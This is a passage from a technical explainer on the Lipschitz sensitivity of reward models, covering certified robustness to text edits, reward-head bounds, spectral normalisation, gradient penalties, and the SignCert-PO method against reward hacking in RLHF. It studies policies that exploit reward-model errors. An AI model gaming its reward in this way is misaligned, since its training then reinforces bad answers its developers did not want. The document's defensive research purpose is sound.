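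Paraphrases can also lie far apart. Casadio and colleagues list "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" as ways of asking the same question. The two have almost no words in common and differ in length, so comparing their token embeddings position by position gives a large distance. A good sentence encoder should place them close together, but it may also place unrelated sentences nearby. When Casadio and colleagues had the chatbot Vicuna rephrase a user's question about whether the other party is human, one result was a question about whether someone enjoys conversation. If that question's embedding lies in the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong.

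A grader needs a large Lipschitz constant to separate correct and incorrect answers whose embeddings are close, but a small one to guarantee similar scores for paraphrases whose embeddings are far apart. Suppose that a correct and an incorrect answer have embeddings 0.1 apart and should differ in score by 2. The grader then needs a constant of at least 20. With a constant of 20, the scores of two paraphrases at distance 3 may differ by up to 60. Lowering the constant to 0.1 would guarantee similar scores for the paraphrases, but it would also force the scores of the correct and incorrect answers to within 0.01 of each other.

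### Insertions, deletions and tokenizers

Comparing texts position by position works badly when someone adds or removes a token. Adding "So" to the front of a 400-token answer shifts every original token one place to the right. If the embeddings of neighbouring tokens are typically 1 apart, the insertion moves the input by about √400 = 20 in Euclidean distance, whereas replacing one token with another at distance 1 moves it by 1. The two inputs also have different lengths, so one has to pad the shorter before subtracting them.

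Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, avoids the problem. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, so adding "So" anywhere counts as one edit. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) also lists Hamming distance, which counts only replacements, and a semantic distance, and notes that the choice of distance and budget determines which changes a robustness claim covers.

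One can count edits in characters or in tokens, and the two counts may differ. Suppose a tokenizer encodes "helpful" as one token but splits the misspelling "helpfjl" into "help", "f" and "jl". Changing one character then replaces one token and inserts two more, which shifts every later token. A bound of 4 per token edit would allow this typo to move the score by up to 12. Converting a per-token bound into a per-character bound requires knowing the largest number of token edits that one character edit can cause. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes the lack of this constant for tokenizers as an obstacle to certifying modern text classifiers.

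Edit distance doesn't measure meaning either. Changing one character turns "now" into "not", so some tests in the study of CLIP's encoder didn't allow edits that create a new English word.

### Lipschitz bounds in edit distance

Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced LipsLev, a method that computes a Lipschitz bound directly in edit distance. It applies to classifiers that read text character by character, pass the character embeddings through convolutional layers with ReLU, sum the results over all positions and apply a final linear layer.

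Edit distance makes sense for the characters but not for the hidden layers, which contain sequences of real vectors. LipsLev therefore uses a related measure, the ERP distance, between layers. It lines up two sequences in the cheapest way, where matching two vectors costs the distance between them and inserting or deleting a vector costs that vector's length. Each layer then has a finite Lipschitz constant, and the constants multiply as usual. For a grader with a single score, the result is

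|r(S) − r(S′)| ≤ ‖w‖ · M(K₁) · … · M(K_l) · M(E) · d(S, S′),

where d is the edit distance between the texts S and S′. The factor M(E) is the most that one edit can change the sequence of embeddings, which is either the length of the longest embedding or the greatest distance between two embeddings, whichever is larger. Each M(K) is the sum of the norms of the weight matrices in a convolution's kernel, because one input vector contributes to several neighbouring outputs. The vector w holds the final weights.

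In the three-word example, an answer is any sequence of "good", "fine" and "bad", and its score is the sum of the scores of its words. "Good" has the longest embedding, with length 1.02, so the bound is 2.06 × 3 × 1.02 ≈ 6.31 per edit. The true constant is 2.3, reached by inserting or deleting "good". If one answer leads another by 20, the bound guarantees that three edits to either answer cannot reverse their order, while the true constant would guarantee this for eight edits.

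Ordinary training produced classifiers without useful certificates, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues divided each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant during training, which keeps the bound for the whole network at 1 or less. They tested networks with a single convolutional layer on four data sets. The table's third column gives the share of texts that the classifier still labels correctly whichever one-character edit is made, found by trying every edit. The figures for each data set use the vector norm that certified the most texts at one edit.

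| Data set | Accuracy | Correct after any one edit | Certified for one edit | Certified for two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 5.90% |

The Fake-News figures come from only 50 texts. On the other data sets, LipsLev certified between two fifths and two thirds of the texts that were robust to one edit. On AG-News, where a text can have more than 85,000 variants one edit away, trying every edit took 29 seconds per text, while LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second. Exhaustive checking was infeasible for two edits. Earlier interval methods have trouble even with replacements, because any character can change at any position, so the smallest box around all the results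 contains every text of the same length.

The certificates came with a large loss of accuracy. On SST-2, ordinary training reached between 86% and 89%, depending on the norm, while classifiers with the bound held at 1 reached between 63% and 67%. Always choosing the more common label gives 55.7%. Penalising the bound during training, which Kuang and colleagues found effective for small image classifiers, did not help here. A weak penalty left almost no certificates. A strong one produced many, but this was because the classifiers gave nearly every text the same label, and a constant function is perfectly robust.

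Longer texts were easier to certify. Certified AG-News texts averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the rest. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that this is because one character matters less to the meaning of a long text. Summing over positions may also contribute, because a longer text can build up a larger lead for the predicted class while the maximum effect of one edit stays the same.

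LipsLev does not cover transformers, which have no global Lipschitz constant and usually come with a tokenizer. Random deletion avoids both obstacles. It deletes each token with probability p, scores the remaining text, and averages the scores over all the random deletions. If two texts differ by one token edit, the edited token is deleted with probability p, which leaves the same text in both cases. The scores can differ only when that token is kept, so if the grader's scores lie between 0 and B, the two averages differ by at most (1 − p)B. With B = 10 and p = 0.9, the averaged grader has a Lipschitz bound of 1 per token edit, whatever its architecture. However, it has to score answers with about nine tenths of their tokens missing. One also has to estimate the average from a sample of deletions, so in practice the guarantee holds only with high probability.

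*AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletions with an adjustable rate to certify text classifiers against insertions, deletions and substitutions. The paper notes that edit distance is no longer symmetric if it allows deletions but not insertions, or the reverse. When both are allowed, a certificate covers both padding and trimming, because undoing r insertions takes exactly r deletions (*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, 2026).

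### Embeddings that merge different answers

If two different answers have the same embedding, the distance between them is zero, and any Lipschitz bound correctly implies that their scores are equal. The reward model then can't distinguish them, even if one is much better than the other.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study how the choice of representation affects reward models that compute a score from an embedding. They give an example with three answers to one prompt, described by two features: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (1, 1). People prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. An embedding that keeps only the first feature is the same for A and C, so the Bradley–Terry model must predict that people choosing between them pick each half the time, although they pick C two thirds of the time.

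Keeping both features separates all three answers but does not solve the problem. To match a preference of two thirds, the preferred answer must score log 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than the other. The three differences around the circle would then have to add up to 2.08, but score differences around a circle always add up to 0. In this example, the best scores under either embedding are equal for all three answers, and the average loss per pair is 0.057 above the minimum.

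Dong and colleagues prove that this excess splits into an embedding loss, which is the information lost by merging answers, and an agreement cost, which arises when no single score can reproduce the preferences that remain visible. Making an embedding finer cannot increase the embedding loss, as they measure it, and cannot decrease a lower bound on the agreement cost. In experiments with artificial data and with people's ratings of jokes and sushi, an embedding of intermediate size often gave the smallest total excess. A grader that merges some answers may therefore fit people's choices better than one that separates them all.

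Merging answers does little harm when people judge them alike. Dong and colleagues make this precise by applying a Lipschitz condition to the annotators' judgments instead of to the grader. If one edit changes any annotator's value for an answer by at most 0.1, and the embedding merges only answers within two edits of each other, the typical error in the predicted preference is at most 0.1. This condition is strong for text, because inserting the word "not" can turn a correct answer into a false one.

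## The reward head and the hidden states it reads

In most language reward models, the reward head is a linear function of the last hidden state h:

r = w·h + b,

where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. For a given distance between the hidden states of two answers, the length of w limits how far apart their scores can be.

### The head inequality

Let h and h′ be the hidden states of two texts. The constant b cancels, so

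r − r′ = w·(h − h′) = ‖w‖ ‖h − h′‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and h − h′. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, hence

|r − r′| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖h − h′‖.

The two sides are equal when h − h′ points in the same direction as w or the opposite direction. In the small grader, w is (0.5, 2), with length 2.06. Moving the hidden state by (0.1, 0.4), which is parallel to w, raises the score by 0.85, the largest increase possible for a change of length 0.41. Moving it by (0.4, −0.1), which has the same length but is perpendicular to w, leaves the score unchanged.

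The head's exact Lipschitz constant is ‖w‖, the norm of its weight vector, which can be calculated in one pass over a few thousand numbers. The map from the text to the hidden state h is much harder to bound because it runs through every layer of the transformer. In the rough estimate for a 32-layer model, the attention and normalisation layers alone contributed a factor of about 10²⁶⁷. Multiplying the bounds for the two parts can add further slack, since edits to the text may move h mostly at right angles to w, and movement in those directions doesn't change the score.

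The inequality also works in reverse. If two answers differ in score by m, their hidden states must be at least m/‖w‖ apart.

### A limit on the range of scores

Some reward models may apply a normalisation layer to the last hidden state before the head reads it. In that case the scores have a fixed range, whatever the earlier layers do. Suppose the layer is RMSNorm with learned scales γ and width d, and let x be the vector that enters it. Then

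w·h = w·(γ ⊙ x√d / ‖x‖) = √d · (w ⊙ γ)·(x / ‖x‖).

The vector x/‖x‖ has length 1, so for every text

−‖w ⊙ γ‖√d ≤ w·h ≤ ‖w ⊙ γ‖√d.

This limit is derived from the definition of RMSNorm, not from experiments. The small ε in implementations only shortens h, so the limit still holds. With d = 2,048 and ‖w ⊙ γ‖ = 1, the score without b lies between about −45 and 45, so the scores of two texts can differ by at most about 90. With LayerNorm, the range is no wider, but its centre shifts by w·β, where β is the layer's learned bias. A reward model without a normalisation layer at this point has no such limit, so one has to check the model's code.

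The range is wide compared with the scores training needs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 5 already means people prefer the higher-scoring answer 99.3% of the time. If x pointed in a random direction, w·h would typically be around 1 in size, so a policy that finds unusual texts could in principle raise the score far above ordinary values. The range limit also doesn't restrict how suddenly the score changes, so it allows a jump from −45 to 45 when one token is replaced. It is still more informative than a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁷, which allows a change far larger than 90 for any token replacement.

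### How training spreads the hidden states

By the head inequality, a reward model can increase a score gap by lengthening w or by moving the hidden states apart. (It can also turn their difference towards w.) Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that Bradley–Terry training leaves the length of w almost unchanged. For a pair with chosen answer c, rejected answer r and score difference Δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to w has length

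σ(−Δ) · ‖h_c − h_r‖.

Early in training, the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers are close together, and later σ(−Δ) is small for pairs that the model ranks correctly, so the gradient on w is small at both stages. Developers usually initialise w with a length of about 1, and it was still near 1 when Hong and colleagues finished training their models. The distance between the two hidden states grew instead, and varied more from pair to pair. This growth happens in the transformer, so the head's Lipschitz constant doesn't reflect it.

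Hong and colleagues argue that a wide spread in the lengths of hidden states is the main cause of over-optimisation. A reward model is over-optimised, in their sense, when it becomes more accurate on familiar data while its accuracy on new prompts, or on answers from new language models, stagnates or falls. To measure this, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges. They trained reward models on 51,200 pairs of answers written by 17 language models, then tested them on answers from four others. In one case, the rank correlation with ArmoRM was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the answers also came from new language models.

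Their remedy, batch sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss:

Bradley–Terry loss + λ · (average of all scores in the batch)².

The penalised reward models agreed best with ArmoRM in all four test conditions, and their hidden states varied less in length. A loss that Hong and colleagues expected to increase this variation gave consistently lower accuracy than the plain loss. But a loss that removed the effect of the scores' size also did worse, so some variation in length seems to be useful.

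Differentiating the penalty for a batch of n scores gives the same gradient for every answer, 2/n times the batch average. Their explanation instead gives a gradient proportional to each answer's own score, which would restrain extreme scores most. A batch with scores of 50 and −50 has an average of zero and incurs no penalty, so the formula doesn't explain the narrower spread that was measured.

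Hong and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter reward models and compared them on RM-Bench, a test whose hard pairs differ only subtly:

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

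The penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Hong and colleagues consider this worthwhile because RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a policy trained with the reward model performs.

They then used the reward model with λ = 0.001 to train a small policy. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers, the policy's average answer length was 1,337, against 2,180 with the unpenalised reward model and 2,247 before reinforcement learning. Its length-corrected win rate was 9.02%, against 8.41% with the unpenalised model. They describe this as a 7% increase, which is relative; the absolute gain is 0.6 percentage points, a less clear effect than the shorter answers.

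### How distance biases learning

The factor ‖h_c − h_r‖ in the gradient also gives more weight to pairs whose hidden states are far apart, an effect that Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) examine in *When Distance Distracts*. Suppose a reward model ranks two pairs wrongly, each by a margin of 1. The factor σ(−Δ) is 0.73 for both. If the hidden states are 10 apart in one pair and 0.5 apart in the other, the gradients for w have lengths of 7.3 and 0.37. The first pair changes w twenty times as much, although the model is equally wrong about both.

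This relation is exact for the head. For the transformer's own weights, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper limit proportional to the distance, assuming that the transformer behaves smoothly. Measurements support their result, however. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient of the whole model grew steadily with distance. On RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs, the reasoning category had both the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. A typical pair in that category consists of a correct program and a nearly identical one with a logical error.

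Their correction, NormBT, multiplies the loss for each pair by

μ / ‖h_c − h_r‖,

where μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches. Pairs with close hidden states then count for more and distant pairs for less. Xie and colleagues tested it with two base models and two data sets. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by between 1.2 and 1.7 percentage points in the four combinations, and accuracy on reasoning by between 3.3 and 7.6. The extra correct rankings were concentrated among pairs with small distances. In best-of-N selection, a larger reward model that served as the judge also gave higher scores to the answers NormBT selected.

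In one of these combinations, the penalty from Hong and colleagues averaged 72.23%, compared with 72.25% for the plain loss and 73.57% for NormBT. Adding a LayerNorm before the head also gave 72.25%. LayerNorm standardises the scale of each hidden state but leaves some pairs much closer together than others.

If ‖w‖ is 1 and two hidden states are 0.5 apart, the head inequality means their scores differ by at most 0.5, a preference probability of at most 62%. For the model to rank a correct program confidently above a faulty copy, training must move their hidden states apart, which makes the transformer more sensitive to the line that differs. NormBT gives such pairs more weight, so improving a reward model this way may well increase its Lipschitz constant.

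### Changing the weights instead of the input

Either factor in the product w·h can be uncertain. The head inequality keeps the weights w fixed and lets the hidden state h vary. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the hidden states fixed and calculates how much the head's weights would have to change to reverse the direction of the policy's training on an answer.

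The calculation applies to methods that compare answers in groups. The policy writes K answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score:

A_j = r_j − (r_1 + … + r_K)/K = w·(h_j − h̄),

where h̄ is the mean of the K hidden states. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Ono and colleagues assume that reward hacking often arises when the sign is wrong, so that training reinforces a bad answer.

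Now replace w by w + δ. The advantage becomes

A_j + δ·(h_j − h̄),

and by the same reasoning as for the head inequality, the added term is at most ‖δ‖ ‖h_j − h̄‖ in size. The sign therefore cannot change as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

The radius Δ_j is exact, because a change in w of this length, directed along h_j − h̄ or against it, brings the advantage to zero. The radius equals ‖w‖ times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and h_j − h̄, so it never exceeds ‖w‖ and depends on the direction in which an answer differs from the group mean, but not on how far. A distant answer has a small radius only if most of its difference from the mean has no effect on the score.

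The method, SignCert-PO, gives each answer the least favourable advantage that any change of length ε or less could produce. This amounts to multiplying A_j by the weight

1 − ε/Δ_j.

For a group of three answers with w = (1, 0) and ε = 0.5:

| Answer | h_j − h̄ | Advantage | Radius | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 4) | 1 | 0.24 | −1.06 | −1.06 |
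| 3 | (−3, −4) | −3 | 0.6 | 0.17 | −0.5 |

Answer 2 scores above the mean, but SignCert-PO makes it less likely. Ono and colleagues describe the method as down-weighting fragile answers, but they do not cut the weights off at zero, so the advantage changes sign for every answer with a radius below ε. They choose ε separately for each batch so that a fixed share of the answers, from 10% to 50% in the settings they tried, has a radius below it. The change can be large even for an answer that scores close to the mean. An answer just above the mean gets a new advantage of about −ε‖h_j − h̄‖, and one just below it gets about +ε‖h_j − h̄‖.

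The method adds negligible computation because the reward model has already calculated every h_j to score the answers. It also does not need a second reward model or the original preference data.

### Win rates

To measure whether this reduces reward hacking, Ono and colleagues used a stronger model as a stand-in for human preferences. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained a smaller reward model on those labels. The policy learned only from the smaller model. They then used the stronger model to measure how often the policy's answers beat reference answers. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and following general instructions (AlpacaFarm). The plain method is Dr.GRPO, which uses the advantages unchanged, and the next column gives the best of three earlier methods for reducing reward hacking.

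| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Dr.GRPO | Best earlier method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

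SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings. Some of its leads are smaller than the variation between training runs, and several figures for the earlier methods come from a single run. Ono and colleagues also tuned each method by its win rate on the evaluation prompts, which probably makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

SignCert-PO's largest lead over Dr.GRPO, 39 points with Pythia 1B, arose mostly because Dr.GRPO's policy improved and then deteriorated during training. Dr.GRPO's best win rate during training was 55.8%, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO, so stopping at that peak would have closed most of the difference. Both methods collapsed when the penalty on departures from the initial policy was very weak.

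The hidden states contributed less than the size of the advantage. When Ono and colleagues replaced the radius with |A_j|/‖w‖, which ranks answers only by the size of their advantage, the win rate with Pythia 1B was 54.3%. Also dividing by ‖h_j − h̄‖ raised it to 60.0%. SignCert-PO didn't help with every reward model. After 20 passes over the preference data had overfitted the Pythia 1B reward model, Dr.GRPO won 64% of comparisons, while SignCert-PO won between 43% and 56%, depending on the share of answers it reversed.

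### Noise in the input embeddings

Ono and colleagues also tested whether the radius predicts stability when something other than the head changes. For 500 prompts with eight answers each, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate to the input token embeddings, and repeated the test with ten samples of noise. Answers with a larger radius kept the sign of their advantage more often. The rank correlation between the radius and the share of signs preserved was 0.67. It was 0.72 when they instead added noise to all the reward model's weights.

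The radius is therefore a useful indicator of which advantages are fragile. This is partly expected, because |A_j| is the numerator of the radius and a large advantage is harder to reverse by any means. The test doesn't separate the contribution of |A_j| from that of the hidden states.

The radius guarantees the sign only against changes in w, with every hidden state held fixed. It does not cover edits to the text, which change the hidden states and leave w alone. Random noise is also a weaker test than a deliberate search, because it seldom points in the most damaging direction. The guarantee also does not extend to weights outside the head. Ono and colleagues prove that the corresponding radius for all the weights, calculated from the gradient, is never larger and may be smaller.

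For changed hidden states they give a separate radius, |A_j|/‖w‖, which follows from the head inequality. In the three-answer example it is 2, 1 and 3, so answer 3 is now the most stable, while answer 1 had the largest radius for changes in the weights. This guarantee is valid when only answer j changes. If someone rewords the prompt, all K hidden states can move at once, and the mean may shift against the answer. The safe distance for each is then

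|A_j| / (2(1 − 1/K)‖w‖),

which for eight answers is |A_j|/(1.75‖w‖). To turn that distance into a guarantee about text, one still has to bound how far an edit can move the hidden states, and for a standard transformer the available bounds are too large to certify any actual edit.

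## Training graders to be less sensitive

To make a grader's scores less sensitive, developers have to change its training, because a tighter method of analysis does not change the grader itself. They can limit the spectral norm of each weight matrix (spectral normalisation) or add a term to the training loss that penalises steep changes in the score (a gradient penalty).

### Spectral normalisation

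Miyato and colleagues introduced spectral normalisation in 2018 for image generators. These train against a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell generated images from real ones. At each training step, the method does the following for every layer:

1. It estimates the largest singular value σ of the weight matrix W, usually with a single round of power iteration that starts from the previous step's vector.
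2. It replaces W by W/σ, or, in a milder version, shrinks W only if σ exceeds a cap β.
3. It computes the scores with the new matrices and updates the weights as usual.

If the activations have Lipschitz constant 1, dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm σ gives a product bound of 1, while capping each norm at β gives a bound of at most βᵏ for k layers. A cap of 2 on ten layers still allows a bound of 1,024. Power iteration slightly underestimates σ, so the true norms can slightly exceed the limit.

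Applying this limit to a feed-forward ReLU grader without biases after training has no useful effect, because it only rescales the scores. During training, the limit prevents the network from reducing the Bradley–Terry loss by scaling up its scores. The network has to learn features that separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones without exceeding a fixed steepness.

Division also shrinks singular values that were never too large. Newhouse and colleagues therefore developed two alternatives. Spectral capping lowers only the singular values above the cap, and the "spectral hammer" resets only the largest one. For a matrix with singular values 4, 3 and 1 and a cap of 2, the results are:

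| Method | New singular values | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation, scaled to the cap | 2, 1.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| Exact capping | 2, 2, 1 | 2 |
| Spectral hammer | 2, 3, 1 | 3 |

The hammer can leave the norm above the cap, as it does here. Exact capping would require a full singular value decomposition at every step, which takes too long, so Newhouse and colleagues approximate it with polynomials. Replacing W by W − αWWᵀW turns each singular value s into s − αs³, and a second step adds α times the cube of the result. With α = 0.1, the two steps reduce a singular value of 2 to 1.37 but a value of 0.5 only to 0.499.

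Keeping the norm under a cap requires knowing how much an update can raise it. The Muon optimiser limits the spectral norm of each update to the learning rate η, so ordinary weight decay, which multiplies W by 1 − λη at each step, is enough to enforce a cap. The norm w stops growing when w = w(1 − λη) + η, which gives w = 1/λ. AdamW, a more common optimiser, has no such limit. Newhouse and colleagues compared the two in 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and transformers, and Muon consistently reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound.

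### Gradient penalties

A gradient penalty leaves the weights free and acts on the slope of the score:

training loss + λ · average of (‖∇r(x)‖ − k)².

To apply a gradient penalty, the developer picks some inputs x at each training step and computes the gradient of the score with respect to each one. The penalty grows as the length of this gradient, which is the slope at x, moves away from a target k. A one-sided version penalises only slopes above k. Updating the weights requires differentiating the penalty, which already contains a derivative, and this takes extra memory.

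The penalty guarantees nothing between the sampled inputs. Take the one-dimensional grader

r(x) = 100·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.6).

The score is flat at 0 and at 1, so a one-sided penalty at those two points is zero. But the score rises by 10 between 0.5 and 0.6, so the Lipschitz constant is 100. The original gradient penalty, also designed for image generators, reduces the risk of missing a steep stretch by sampling random points on the straight lines between real and generated images. In this example, a random point between 0 and 1 would land on the steep stretch one time in ten. When inputs have thousands of coordinates, the sampled lines cover almost none of the space.

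A gradient penalty works with any differentiable network. Spectral normalisation alone gives no finite bound for a standard transformer, because attention has no global Lipschitz constant, but a developer can still compute the gradient of the transformer's score with respect to the token embeddings and penalise it. The gaps between the samples where the gradient is penalised matter a great deal for text, because replacing a word jumps from one embedding to another, and the slope at the first may be a poor predictor of the score at the second.

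*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) compares the memory use of the two methods when training a network to control a humanoid robot's legs. The network is a policy, not a grader, but the calculations are the same. Training took 18.98 GB of graphics memory with a gradient penalty. With spectral normalisation it took 12.08 GB, about the same as with neither method.

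On the real robot, the unconstrained policy vibrated and failed to walk, while both constrained policies walked steadily. The spectrally normalised policy followed speed commands less accurately than the gradient-penalty policy, with an average error in forward walking of 0.0315 compared with 0.0155. Shin and colleagues set the spectrally normalised policy's bound by multiplying the last layer by a coefficient. A coefficient of 0.2 worked best, while 1.0 made the movements jerky and 0.1 stopped the policy from learning.

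### Rewards learned from an expert's behaviour

In adversarial imitation learning, the learner has recordings of an expert but is given no reward function. A discriminator estimates D, the probability that a state and action came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner's reward is −log(1 − D), which rises as its behavior becomes harder to distinguish from the expert's. The discriminator is therefore a grader, but it keeps training alongside the learner, while developers usually freeze a language reward model.

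Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested their method with and without a gradient penalty on the discriminator. The learners controlled simulated bodies, from a pendulum with one motor to a humanoid with 17 controls. For each task, the learner had at most ten demonstrations, thinned to about 50 time steps each. The method was off-policy, meaning the learner stored its past actions and trained on them repeatedly. The researchers ran each variant with five random seeds and measured success by the simulator's own score, which they withheld from the learner.

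| Discriminator training | Result |
|---|---|
| No constraint | Almost no reward |
| Spectral normalisation | Slightly better |
| Spectral normalisation and randomised expert labels | Much better, but far below the expert |
| Gradient penalty | Close to the expert |

The difference was large on every task except the easiest, the pendulum. One-sided and two-sided penalties gave similar results. Blondé and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, the penalty is necessary and sufficient for near-expert performance.

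The result for spectral normalisation complicates this conclusion. The reward −log(1 − D) is the softplus of the input to the discriminator's final sigmoid, and softplus has Lipschitz constant 1. If all the weight norms are close to 1 and the activations don't stretch distances, the reward is therefore about 1-Lipschitz everywhere. The learner still did badly, so a low Lipschitz constant was not enough on its own. The limit may have made the rewards too flat to guide the learner, but the experiment doesn't test this.

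A later study of more than 500,000 trained agents, which Blondé and colleagues discuss, also weakens the claim that limiting the Lipschitz constant is necessary. Spectral normalisation and gradient penalties were among the best methods, but standard techniques against overfitting that don't limit the constant directly, such as dropout and weight decay, often performed just as well.

The penalty mattered much less in on-policy learning, where the learner trains only on its latest behaviour. Learners reached peak performance without it, and did so sooner on two of five tasks. On the other three, the penalty sped up learning, most clearly for the humanoid. The on-policy result is probably the better guide for language models, because their reinforcement learning usually scores fresh answers from the current policy.

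### A limit on the discriminator is not a limit on the reward

Blondé and colleagues penalise the slope of D, but the learner receives −log(1 − D). If D has slope at most k, the slope of the reward is at most k/(1 − D). For the alternative reward log D, it is at most k/D:

| D | Limit for −log(1 − D) | Limit for log D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01k | 100k |
| 0.5 | 2k | 2k |
| 0.99 | 100k | 1.01k |

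D is near 0 for an untrained learner, so the reward, −log(1 − D), is least steep at the start of training, when Blondé and colleagues expect smoothness to help most. They argue that D should then rise only to about 0.5, where the discriminator cannot tell learner from expert, so the reward stays reasonably smooth throughout. But a policy that exploits errors in the discriminator could push D well above 0.5, where the limit is weakest.

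### From steep rewards to steep values

Blondé and colleagues argue that off-policy learning needs the penalty because of the value network, which estimates the total future reward from a given state and action. A discriminator that memorises the few expert recordings gives high rewards at those points and low ones close by. The value network learns partly from its own earlier estimates, so it reproduces these narrow peaks, and the policy then overfits to them.

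A short calculation shows how steepness can accumulate. Suppose the reward has Lipschitz constant δ, the environment and policy involve no randomness, and a change of 1 in the current state and action changes the next state and action by at most c. The reward k steps later then changes by at most δcᵏ. If each later reward counts γ times as much as the one before it, the total changes by at most

δ(1 + γc + γ²c² + …) = δ / (1 − γc),

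as long as γc is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and c = 1, the value can be 100 times as steep as the reward. With c = 1.02 the sum has no limit.

Blondé and colleagues publish a smaller bound, δ/√(1 − γ²C), where C comes from limits on the steepness of the environment and the policy, but this bound is incorrect. If the state s never changes, the policy ignores the state, and the reward is δs, then C is 1 and the value is δs/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, the value has slope 100δ, but the formula gives a bound of only 7.1δ. Their proof assumes that the squared length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the squared lengths, which is false when the terms point in the same direction. Their broader point that steepness compounds over time is correct.

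A reward model that scores only complete answers is less subject to this effect, because there is only one reward to pass on instead of a thousand.

### Limiting the value network directly

*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* applies both a global and a local Lipschitz bound to value networks in model-based reinforcement learning, where the policy trains partly on simulated experience from a learned model of the environment. The model's predictions are slightly wrong. If a predicted state is off by ε and the value network has Lipschitz constant L, the estimated value can be off by up to Lε.

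*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) uses spectral normalisation for the global limit, with a cap on each layer's spectral norm, and "robust regularisation" for the local one. Robust regularisation searches for a small change to the state that changes the value a lot, then adds the square of that change in value to the loss. Like a gradient penalty, it acts only around sampled inputs, but it measures the change over a finite distance.

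The standard approach replaces the single model with an ensemble, here of seven. In a test on the humanoid, the ensemble's prediction errors were about as large as a single model's. But its predictions were more varied, and the value network that learned from them had a much lower Lipschitz bound, so the errors distorted its values less. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* therefore proposes that ensembles help mainly by making the value network smoother, which a developer can also do directly. With robust regularisation, a single model did as well as the ensemble or better on five simulated robot tasks. On the humanoid it reached the ensemble's final performance with about 60% of the interaction with the environment. Spectral normalisation barely improved on an unregularised single model on the three hardest tasks. It was also slower:

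| Method | Hours on Walker | Hours on Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 29.6 | 34.0 |
| Robust regularisation | 45.4 | 48.3 |
| Spectral normalisation | 54.2 | 57.1 |
| Ensemble | 60.0 | 62.3 |

The global limit did badly because it constrains the network everywhere, including where steepness does no harm. On the Walker task, reducing the errors in the values to the level seen with robust regularisation required a cap of 10 per layer, and the policy performed much worse at that cap. In a simpler pendulum task, networks with a bound of 100 couldn't fit the values well. The fit improved sharply as the bound rose to 1,000, but the learned model caused larger errors in the values as the bound increased. The policy did best with bounds between 1,000 and 4,000.

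Making a reward model less sensitive changes the objective itself, whereas doing the same to a value network, which predicts how much reward a policy will collect, leaves the reward unchanged. A loss of detail in the reward model's scores therefore affects which behaviour the policy learns to prefer.

### Two image classifiers with the same accuracy

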